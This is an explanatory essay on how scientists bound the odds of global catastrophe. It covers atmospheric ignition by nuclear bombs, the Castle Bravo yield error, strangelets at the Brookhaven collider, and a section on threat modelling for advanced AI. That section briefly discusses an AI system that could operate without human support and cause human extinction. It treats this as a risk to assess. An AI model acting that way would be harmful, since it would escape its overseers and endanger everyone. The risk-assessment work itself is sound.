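# Bounding Claimed Physical Mechanisms of Global Catastrophe, from Atmospheric Ignition to Advanced AI

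## What it means to bound a catastrophe mechanism

Several times since the 1940s, scientists have had to judge whether an untested physical process in a bomb test, a particle collider or a new technology could destroy the world or end human life. An official then has to decide whether to go ahead. There is no accident record to consult because nobody has seen such an event, and a trial run could itself cause the disaster. How improbable must the disaster be before it is reasonable to proceed? The physicist Adrian Kent thought this was the obvious question, but wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that nobody seemed ever to have examined it seriously.

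A catastrophe mechanism is a stated physical process by which an event would lead to global destruction. The process has to be stated because a physicist cannot calculate anything from a general feeling that a machine is dangerous. If the claim is that one reaction would set off another, and that the second would spread, a physicist can check each step.

### Bounds, estimates and claims of impossibility

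A bound is an upper limit on how likely or how large something can be, while an estimate is a best guess at the actual value. If physicists show that an experiment has less than one chance in a million of destroying the Earth, the actual chance could still be far lower, or even zero. Kent made this point about the published safety figures for colliders, which he called bounds rather than estimates because every one of them was consistent with no risk at all.

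An official can use such a figure as Kent advised, by treating the bound as the true risk and asking whether to go ahead anyway. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die). Few governments would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 8,000 people. So a bound of one in a million is not reassuring by itself, even if the real danger is nil, though it may form part of a larger case for safety.

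An upper bound can be far above the true value. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) bounded the yearly rate of natural extinction using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At rates above about 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. Ruling out rates that make the chance less than one in ten gives a lower bound of 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, reduces that second figure to 1 in 870,000. All three bounds apply to the same natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and differ only in the length of the record and the confidence required.

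A claim that a catastrophe is impossible puts its risk at zero, whereas a low probability estimate allows that it could happen. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an impossibility claim holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the calculation leaves out the chance of a hidden flaw in that argument (argument failure).

A bound also depends on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The UK's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Extinction would require a disaster to kill virtually everyone, in every environment that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. *Extinction of the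 human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) calls this "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination. An upper bound on the chance of extinction therefore does not limit the chance of mass death. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, but cite one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills over five billion people.

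### The usual arguments

An energy-balance argument aims to show that a process cannot sustain itself because it loses energy faster than it releases it. A damp log burns while someone holds a torch to it and goes out afterwards, because heat escapes faster than the wood supplies it. Physicists at Los Alamos made this kind of argument in the 1940s against the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The approach is attractive because scientists can calculate the gains and losses from known physics, and a large gap between them leaves room for error in each. But the calculation leaves out any reaction that nobody thought of.

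A natural-experiment argument is that a process is safe because it, or something close to it, has happened many times in nature without disaster. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck the Moon for billions of years, and collider safety reviews have treated the Moon's survival as evidence that similar collisions in a machine are harmless. Kent thought such arguments rely on theory more than they seem to, which matters when the theory is what people doubt. Someone still has to use theory to argue that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones, and there may not have been enough natural collisions to give a strong bound.

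Some catastrophes depend on a chain of necessary conditions, and the failure of any one condition prevents the catastrophe. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues for the collider at Brookhaven, lists four conditions for the disaster that worried people most. If four conditions each have a 1 in 100 chance of holding, multiplying gives a 1 in 100 million chance that they all hold. That multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent. If all four look unlikely because of the same theory, they may all hold if that theory is wrong, and the real chance of catastrophe is then closer to the chance that the theory is wrong. The number of conditions is also partly a matter of taste, since Kent divided the same scenario into five.

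Investigators can reverse the burden of proof by trying as hard as they can to construct a scenario in which the catastrophe happens. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation (a US research institute), described such a project in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One good scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failure to find one is weaker evidence, because it depends on how inventive the searchers were and how long they looked.

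All of these arguments depend on numbers that nobody knows exactly. The usual remedy is a worst-case assumption, a value chosen to make the danger look as large as the evidence allows. For example, Jaffe and colleagues needed to know how common very heavy nuclei are among cosmic rays. Published estimates of their abundance relative to iron ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Jaffe and colleagues used the low estimate, which gave them fewer natural collisions to cite and therefore a weaker but safer bound.

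Scientists disagree about how pessimistic a bound's assumptions should be, even when they agree to go only as far "as the evidence allows". Jaffe and colleagues complained that "no limit is possible" if a critic may assume arbitrarily bad physics. That seems right, because one could always invent a particle with exactly the properties needed to evade a bound. Ord and colleagues have the opposite worry, that using extreme values for the known quantities doesn't protect against a mistake in the theory or the arithmetic. Both can be true, and a worst-case figure is best read as covering only uncertainty in the inputs.

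### What a clean record can prove

Natural-experiment arguments depend on a piece of statistics that is simple enough to derive here. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance p of disaster, and that N independent trials have passed without one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. As p rises, this falls, and at some point the record becomes too lucky to credit. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%:

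(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives Np ≈ 3. So after N safe trials, the chance of disaster per trial is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true chance were higher than 3/N, all N trials would be safe less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

If a hypothetical machine has run a million times without harm, the chance of disaster per run is at most about 3 in a million. The total risk of running it another 1,000 times is then at most about 1,000 × 3/1,000,000, or 0.3%.

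That bound would be excellent for a broken window, but it is far too weak for the end of the world. Running more trials at the same scale hardly helps, because the owners would need three trillion safe trials to bring the bound on those 1,000 runs down to one in a billion. Physicists therefore look to cosmic rays, which have been colliding with matter for a very long time.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. Regulatory guidance favours it for assigning a frequency to a side effect discovered only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the resulting figure can be higher than the true frequency. This is because the rule gives an upper bound, while readers expect an estimate.

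The rule holds only if the past trials are comparable to the future ones, and most serious disputes about natural experiments are about whether they are. At a minimum, each past trial must have been at least as likely to cause the disaster as each new one. A million safe runs at low power are weak evidence that high power is safe if the danger begins somewhere in between. The trials must also be independent, or nearly so. A million readings taken in one afternoon may amount to a single trial if they all depended on conditions that happened to be safe that day.

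A bound also depends on whether the harm would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for finding harm were, and how many patients took part and for how long. The same questions apply to planets, since a disaster that takes a billion years to develop could be under way on one that looks healthy. Observers must also be able to see failures as well as successes, which is difficult when a failure would have killed them (an observer selection effect).

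Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derive a bound from the survival record of *Homo sapiens*, but limit it to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. They say that no similar guarantee covers dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. Even for the old hazards, past conditions may not match present ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the asteroids may be unchanged, but they would now strike a civilisation with its own fragilities, and the bound does not account for how the two interact.

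### When someone may be trying to cause the harm

In the bomb and collider cases, people feared an accident. Much of the concern about advanced AI involves intention, whether of a person using the system or of the system itself, and developers have borrowed methods from security work. One is threat modeling, which means setting out who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, traces threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security. Chin would reserve the term for cases with a threat actor, since some AI risks have no clear actor, and uses "risk pathway modeling" for the general practice.

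A physical attack pathway is a proposed way that an AI system, or people using one, would cause mass harm in the material world. A pathway can be tested only once someone has written out its steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommended that Meta identify the individual steps of each pathway more precisely. There are more proposed pathways than anyone can study properly, so analysts need to triage them into those to study closely, those to watch and those to set aside.

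That sorting depends largely on whether the obstacle is a physical limit or a capability limit. A physical limit is set by natural law and holds however capable the actor is. For example, no amount of intelligence will get more energy out of a reaction than the reaction releases. A capability limit depends on what an actor can do at present, so it may disappear as the actor improves. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four abilities to exterminate humanity, including the ability to keep operating without human support. Lacking any of these is a capability limit, and the team thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

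An assessment that relies on capability limits therefore needs a date, whereas a sound energy-balance argument holds however capable an adversary becomes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls for regular updates to threat models, partly because rising capabilities can shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

Intention also weakens the other arguments. The 3/N rule holds only if future trials resemble past ones, but a person who wants a disaster will look for conditions that the safe trials missed. An accident requires every necessary condition to be met by chance, whereas a deliberate actor works on them one after another. The skill that met the first condition will probably help with the second, so multiplying small probabilities can badly understate the danger. But some catastrophes are so hard to cause that only a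 deliberate effort could succeed. Vermeer wrote that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

An assessor can go wrong by overstating a pathway or by dismissing it. Overstatement may lead a government to give up a useful technology, or to divert effort from a real danger to an imaginary one. Dismissal may leave people undefended against something that can happen. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey acknowledges both hazards, noting that an unlikely pathway can still be credible but that developers, who have limited evidence, must avoid "becoming overly speculative". Ord and colleagues write that the people doing the modelling usually want to find a project safe if they favour it and dangerous if they oppose it.

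The outcome of an experiment seldom settles a dispute over whether it was safe or reckless. If the world survives an experiment that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending it, that result is consistent with either judgment.

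## Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make nuclei of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) fuse and release more energy. He then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If the bomb started that reaction, and the reaction heated the neighbouring air enough to spread, the whole atmosphere might burn.

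J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to cross the country by train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who had worked out the fusion reactions that power the Sun, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. In a 1991 interview with the science writer John Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*), Bethe said he had found it "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the train journey to July 1943, but Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that Oppenheimer left from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's memory better.

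The best-known answer to Teller's question is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, usually called LA-602. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Some accounts wrongly place it before Trinity. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, dates the announcement of LA-602's findings to six months before the test. The mistake is understandable, because Los Alamos did study the problem during the war. Bethe remembered Teller giving it to Konopinski there, and Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. So the scientists at Trinity already had a calculation, probably a similar one, but LA-602 is not proof of exactly what they knew.

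### Why the fire goes out

In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that a patch of air had already been heated to an arbitrary temperature, then compared how fast it would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy.

The reaction that worried them most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. They credited it with 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles). Burning a carbon atom in a fire releases about four millionths of one MeV. How often the reaction happens depends on its cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, which physicists measure in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is then

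gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross-section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at that temperature. The ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. For a cross-section of 2 barns, the gain comes to 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, with the temperature T also in MeV. One MeV of temperature is about 11.6 billion degrees.

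The losses begin when the new helium nuclei collide with their surroundings. They share energy readily with other nuclei, which have roughly similar masses, and much less readily with electrons. The nuclei therefore heat up first and the electrons stay cooler. But whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, which carry energy out of the region because hot air is transparent to them. Nitrogen is a poor fuel because its nuclei, with seven times the charge of hydrogen nuclei, make passing electrons radiate more strongly and also repel each other more strongly.

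LA-602 defines the safety factor as the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. As long as it is above 1, the reaction dies out. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) puts the losses at about a thousand times the gains at roughly 1 MeV. The wartime version of the calculation gave a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. Just beyond 10 MeV, the factor in LA-602 is only about 1.6. It falls because hotter nuclei overcome their repulsion and fuse far more often, while the electrons, which radiate the energy away, stay cooler than the nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this decline the only "disquieting feature" of their result.

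The margin of 1.6 is small, but it applies to air at 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, which a bomb can't reach. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* five months before LA-602, put the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, a hundred thousand times cooler. That is also cooler than the centre of the Sun, where a reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take several million years to use up the carbon. Bethe estimated that this fell short of an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. Heating a tiny spot to 10 MeV wouldn't be enough either, because the particles carrying the energy would escape from it. LA-602 puts the minimum radius of the heated air at nearly 60 metres.

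An obvious objection to this argument is that a real fireball isn't transparent, so trapped radiation might keep the fire going. Wiescher and Langanke reproduce a photograph of the Trinity fireball 16 milliseconds after detonation and note in the caption that its opacity kept the heat inside. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought trapped radiation could not sustain the fire, because the fire would then have to heat the radiation as well as the air, and radiation at such temperatures absorbs an enormous amount of energy.

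Fusing all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air would release about 55 million joules. In a letter to the US government, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975), Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, made a rough calculation of what would happen if this energy spread between matter and radiation until both were equally hot. Over 99% of the energy would end up as radiation, and the temperature would be below 1.5 thousandths of an MeV, or about 17 million degrees. Even with all its fuel burnt, the air would reach only about 1/700 of the temperature at which energy losses already exceed gains a thousandfold.

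The last margin of safety comes from the scattering of X-rays by electrons, which Compton had discovered two decades earlier. An X-ray loses energy when it hits an electron at rest, but in very hot air the electrons move so fast that the X-ray usually gains energy instead. Most X-rays escape a small ball of hot air before this can happen. In a larger ball they collide with electrons on the way out and carry off extra energy, so the fire would cool faster as it grew. LA-602 concludes that this would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres and make a chain reaction in air impossible, even with bombs far larger than any then planned.

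### Assumptions, measurements and doubts

When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their report, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they adopted a policy "of exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that two nuclei fused every time they touched, which gave the cross-section of 2 barns, and that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although some possible reactions release less.

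In one version they went further and ignored the electrical repulsion between nuclei, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. In reality, two nitrogen nuclei need about 8.5 MeV to touch, and only a very small fraction of slower ones get through the barrier, by quantum tunnelling. They did have measurements for some secondary reactions, in which neutrons or helium nuclei strike nitrogen. Those cross-sections peaked at about an eighth of a barn, so the assumed 2 barns looks generous.

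In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the chance that colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data were needed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measured chance of fusion was smaller than LA-602 had assumed, which is consistent with its assumption being a worst case. The measurement came several years after the question was raised, and several bombs had been exploded in the meantime.

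Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less certain than later summaries suggest. They wrote that it was "unreasonable" to expect the reaction to spread, but added caveats. The air might burn in a more complicated way than the simple advancing front they had analysed. A fire that stopped after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

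The government kept LA-602 secret until 2 February 1973, according to Batzel's 1975 letter. (Wiescher and Langanke give 1979, but that can't be right if the 1975 letter already records the release.) For more than 26 years, outsiders had very little to read besides Bethe's public article. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe in early 1946 that the case for taking any such risk looked weak from outside. He worried about a planned underwater test and about a public revolt against science if the safety argument later turned out to be flimsy.

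Bethe's article reaches a firmer conclusion than LA-602, mainly because he considered the temperatures that bombs actually produce. He also argued from stars, where the elements of air and water are abundant. If those elements reacted easily at 20 million degrees, the stars would have used them up. He called this only supplementary evidence because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were also theoretical. His main reason for confidence was that the calculation extrapolates from laboratory energies to lower ones, where physicists had tested the theory, rather than to higher ones, where he expected surprises. Even so, he thought a fresh check "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

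One of those checks came after Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, warned in the *Bulletin* in November 1975 of an "ultimate catastrophe" in the air or oceans. The government asked Livermore to respond. Livermore modeled a hypothetical energy source of 375 megatons, equivalent to 375 million tons of TNT. It set the nitrogen cross-section for fast nuclei at five times the touching value, and kept it at 1 barn even for nuclei far too slow to fuse in practice. In the calculation, the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the source's energy.

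Batzel also answered a newer proposal, from J. R. McNally, that fast particles might pass a chain reaction from nucleus to nucleus even if the air as a whole was not hot. LA-602 had left this sort of possibility open. Batzel replied that matter slows such particles too quickly and that side reactions absorb them. The measured cross-sections were also more than ten times too small.

For the sea, Livermore assumed more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the part of seawater that fuses most easily. Even then, the fusion burn added only 0.006% to the source's energy before it stopped. In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take for an ocean to burn. It would need twenty times as much deuterium as the real ocean has and an initial release of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons from the largest bomb ever exploded.

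### Where "three in a million" came from

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about the wartime scare in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she wrote, and the project continued.

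That story contains two numbers, a limit on acceptable risk and a calculated risk that fell just below it. Later versions usually merge them. Dudley cited the figure in 1975 as a real probability. The addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

No known calculation supports the second number. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which one could be derived, and Kent found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602's method compares two energy rates, which can show whether a fire goes out but can't give the odds of a catastrophe.

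It is less clear whether Compton said it. Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thought Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Compton died three years after the story appeared and may not have thought a Sunday supplement worth disputing.

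Bethe gave more than one explanation for the figure Buck attributed to Compton. In his reply to Dudley, he said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worried when he gave the interview. In 2000, answering Kent through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". This conflicts with his first explanation, because Buck would not have misunderstood Compton if Compton had made the number up. The two later accounts are consistent with each other and don't require Buck to have made a mistake. Most likely, then, Compton did name a figure, as a measure of the risk he would have tolerated, and nobody had calculated it.

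A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is still a startling risk to accept. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent noted that this doesn't seem to have bothered readers in 1959. People have continued to cite the figure, and the physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate their own "Compton constant".

Bethe also denied that there had ever been a risk to calculate. Yiu reports that Bethe replied to Dudley, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the atmosphere. The measurements and the Livermore calculation leave no realistic way for it to burn, and there was none in 1942 either.

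But the people in charge in 1942 had to act without those results. Bethe was more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as quoted by Time. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier by comparison, but his point about extrapolation is sound. At Trinity, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the air would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's most senior administrators, briefly thought it had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

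### The error at Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A caption in the *Bulletin*'s republication of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* gives the expected yield as six megatons and the actual yield as 15. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account of the test, cites a newspaper report from that April that gave an expected range of four to six megatons and a result of about 14. On either set of figures, the yield was more than twice what Los Alamos had expected. The designers had treated one ingredient of the fuel as inert in their model, but it reacted in the explosion.

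This is an uncomfortable precedent for LA-602. The same laboratory had modeled the same kind of physics, and its result was much too low because the model left out a reaction. The theory of nuclear reactions was sound and so, as far as anyone knows, was the arithmetic. An energy-balance argument like the one in LA-602 could be wrong for the same reason.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 also omitted the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction releases too little energy to matter for ignition, but leaving it out meant that the Los Alamos study missed a global effect of bombs on the atmosphere. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

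An omission that caused an error as large as Bravo's, a factor of about 2.5, would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV and left only the scattering effect to stop the reaction from spreading. At the temperatures that bombs produce, it would have made no practical difference. The Bravo designers also wanted a best estimate, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set every uncertain input to make ignition more likely.

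A reaction missing from the calculation could in principle change the result by more than a factor of 2.5. Batzel's calculation for completely burnt air partly guards against this, because it depends very little on which reaction releases the energy. The energy held by radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so doubling the energy released would make the air only 19% hotter. This argument assumes that radiation drains the heat faster than the fire can spread, which Batzel wrote is the case even with enormously exaggerated cross-sections.

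The difficulty bomb designers had in igniting fusion fuel is also evidence against atmospheric ignition. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, and later found it very difficult. They had overestimated how easily the fuel would ignite, an error in the opposite direction from the one at Bravo. Nitrogen is far harder to fuse than deuterium, so if deuterium is hard to ignite even with a weapon designed for the purpose, a bomb is unlikely to ignite the air.

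Bravo therefore gives little reason to doubt that the atmosphere is safe, but more reason to question how confident anyone should have been in July 1945, when no one had measured nitrogen fusion and a handful of colleagues had checked one another's lists of reactions. It also supports Bethe's demand for a new check before each improved bomb, and suggests that the check should allow for a much larger yield than the designers expect. Livermore's 375 megatons was 25 times Bravo's yield.

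## Strangelets and the Brookhaven collider

The fear of atmospheric ignition concerned ordinary nitrogen, which physicists could eventually measure in an accelerator. In 1999 a similar fear arose about a substance nobody had ever seen. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would send gold nuclei in opposite directions around a ring nearly four kilometres long and smash them together. It was built to recreate a state of matter from the universe's first microsecond.

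Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, traces the scare to a magazine article about RHIC in March 1999. Worried readers wrote in, one asking whether the machine might make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets, tiny lumps of a new and stable form of matter. He thought a doomsday "not plausible". That July, *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". By then Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed four physicists to review the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek.

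In January 1978, a committee had already met in Berkeley for a day and a half to discuss whether a new accelerator there could create super-dense matter that would absorb its surroundings. It decided that this would not happen, partly because cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at similar energies for billions of years. The committee's one-page report circulated so little that the laboratory director's office couldn't find a copy when Kapusta asked for one.

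### What a strangelet would do

Protons and neutrons are made of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the lighter two. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so when many are packed together, some have to take high-energy states. If some become strange quarks, they can occupy a separate set of low-energy states, which might reduce the total energy by more than their extra mass adds. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that such "strange matter" might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would not already have turned into it, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

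A strangelet's danger depends on its electric charge. A positively charged one would repel other nuclei, gather electrons and sit in the wall of the machine like an unusual atom. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that, at room temperature, one such strangelet would fuse with hydrogen at a rate per second of a decimal point followed by about 200,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei. It would absorb part of one, briefly become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another. Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop this growth. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) wrote in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth at about a third of a billionth of a gram. Eventually the planet might become a ball about 100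 metres in radius, possibly in an explosion like a supernova.

### Four conditions

The Brookhaven reviewers also dismissed microscopic black holes and a collapse of the vacuum, but spent most of their effort on strangelets. RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet only if four things were true.

A catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable in bulk without the pressure inside a neutron star. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the forces between quarks, is well established but very hard to solve at the relevant density. Jaffe and colleagues judged stability "unlikely, but not impossible". Astronomers had found no sign of strange matter, and searches on Earth for abnormally heavy atoms had found nothing either.

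A collision could make only very small strangelets, and to do harm these would also have to last at least about a hundred-millionth of a second, the time needed to cross the apparatus and reach solid matter. A strangelet's surface adds to its energy, as a water droplet's does, and this matters most when the strangelet is small. In rough models, no small strangelets lasted long enough to be dangerous.

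The collision would then have to produce a strangelet, which is unlikely because strangelets are fragile and gold collisions are violent. Jaffe and colleagues expected the chance to fall steeply as the strangelet's size increased, and to be lower at RHIC than at older, less energetic machines. Experiments at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had already looked for strangelets at those lower energies and found none.

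Finally, the stable form of strange matter would have to be negatively charged. Equal numbers of the three kinds of quark would give no net charge. Because strange quarks are heavier, there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves a positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to push the lump apart. A few early studies found negatively charged strange matter under a wide range of assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that those studies had applied the theory incorrectly.

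These conditions aren't independent, which partly helps the case for safety. Whatever makes strange matter negatively charged also makes it less likely to be stable, and a negative strangelet is harder to produce because it needs more strange quarks. But the reasons for doubting each condition rely heavily on one theory that nobody can solve exactly. Kent, the review's most persistent critic, wrote that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing. He added that if dangerous strangelets could exist and RHIC could make them, the rest of the disaster would be plausible.

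### The evidence from the Moon

Jaffe and colleagues preferred not to rely on theory alone, so they also considered the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays hit iron nuclei on the lunar surface about 60 billion times a second at energies above 10 GeV (billion electronvolts) per proton or neutron. That amounts to about 10²⁸ collisions over five billion years. RHIC's planned ten years of running would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei.

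If every lunar collision were as dangerous as a collision at RHIC, the 3/N rule would limit the chance of disaster to 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per collision, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the whole programme. But lunar collisions differ from RHIC's in their energy, the nuclei involved and the speed of whatever they produce, and correcting for each difference weakens this bound.

Energy matters because when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. A cosmic ray needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to match a head-on collision between two beams of 100 GeV per nucleon. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly as that energy to the power 1.7, so raising the threshold 2,000-fold cuts the number of collisions by a factor of about 400,000. Requiring the cosmic ray to be as heavy as gold cuts it by another factor of 100,000.

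The strangelet's speed is harder to account for. At RHIC a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon it would usually be moving fast, and might break up in collisions with other nuclei before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues modelled a range of possible speeds and found that the Moon was anywhere from slightly better than RHIC to about 300,000 times worse at preserving strangelets. They assumed in their calculation that it was a million times worse.

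| Lunar collisions counted as similar to RHIC's | Number in 5 billion years | Number after the speed penalty | Bound on disaster over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, above 10 GeV | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, above 10 GeV | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

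"Gold" here means any nucleus with more than 70 protons. For the closest match in the table, the Moon gives a bound of 1, which is no bound at all. Even this match uses an iron target, because gold is too rare in lunar soil to be useful.

The bounds are also slightly optimistic. Each is the risk at which the Moon would have suffered one disaster on average, but Kent pointed out in a note added in 2015 that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that level. Requiring the usual 95% confidence would triple each bound.

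Jaffe and colleagues took the strongest bound, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, "very seriously". They thought that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Both judgments are sensible, but they come from theory, so the evidence from the Moon is less independent of theory than it first appears.

### The evidence from exploding stars

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, working at CERN, took the problem of speed more seriously. They supposed that strangelets emerge only at low speed relative to the centre of the collision. Strangelets made on the Moon would then all travel at close to the speed of light, and practically none would survive being stopped. CERN's NA50 experiment had already collected as many lead collisions as RHIC would produce in a century, though at lower energy. Under the same assumption, those collisions are not evidence of safety either,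 because NA50 fired its beam at a stationary target.

Physicists found the natural collider they needed in interstellar space, where cosmic rays occasionally hit each other. A very small fraction of these collisions are nearly head-on and between nuclei of nearly equal energy, so a strangelet produced in one could be moving slowly enough to survive. It would drift through the interstellar gas until a new star swept it up, and then it would consume the star.

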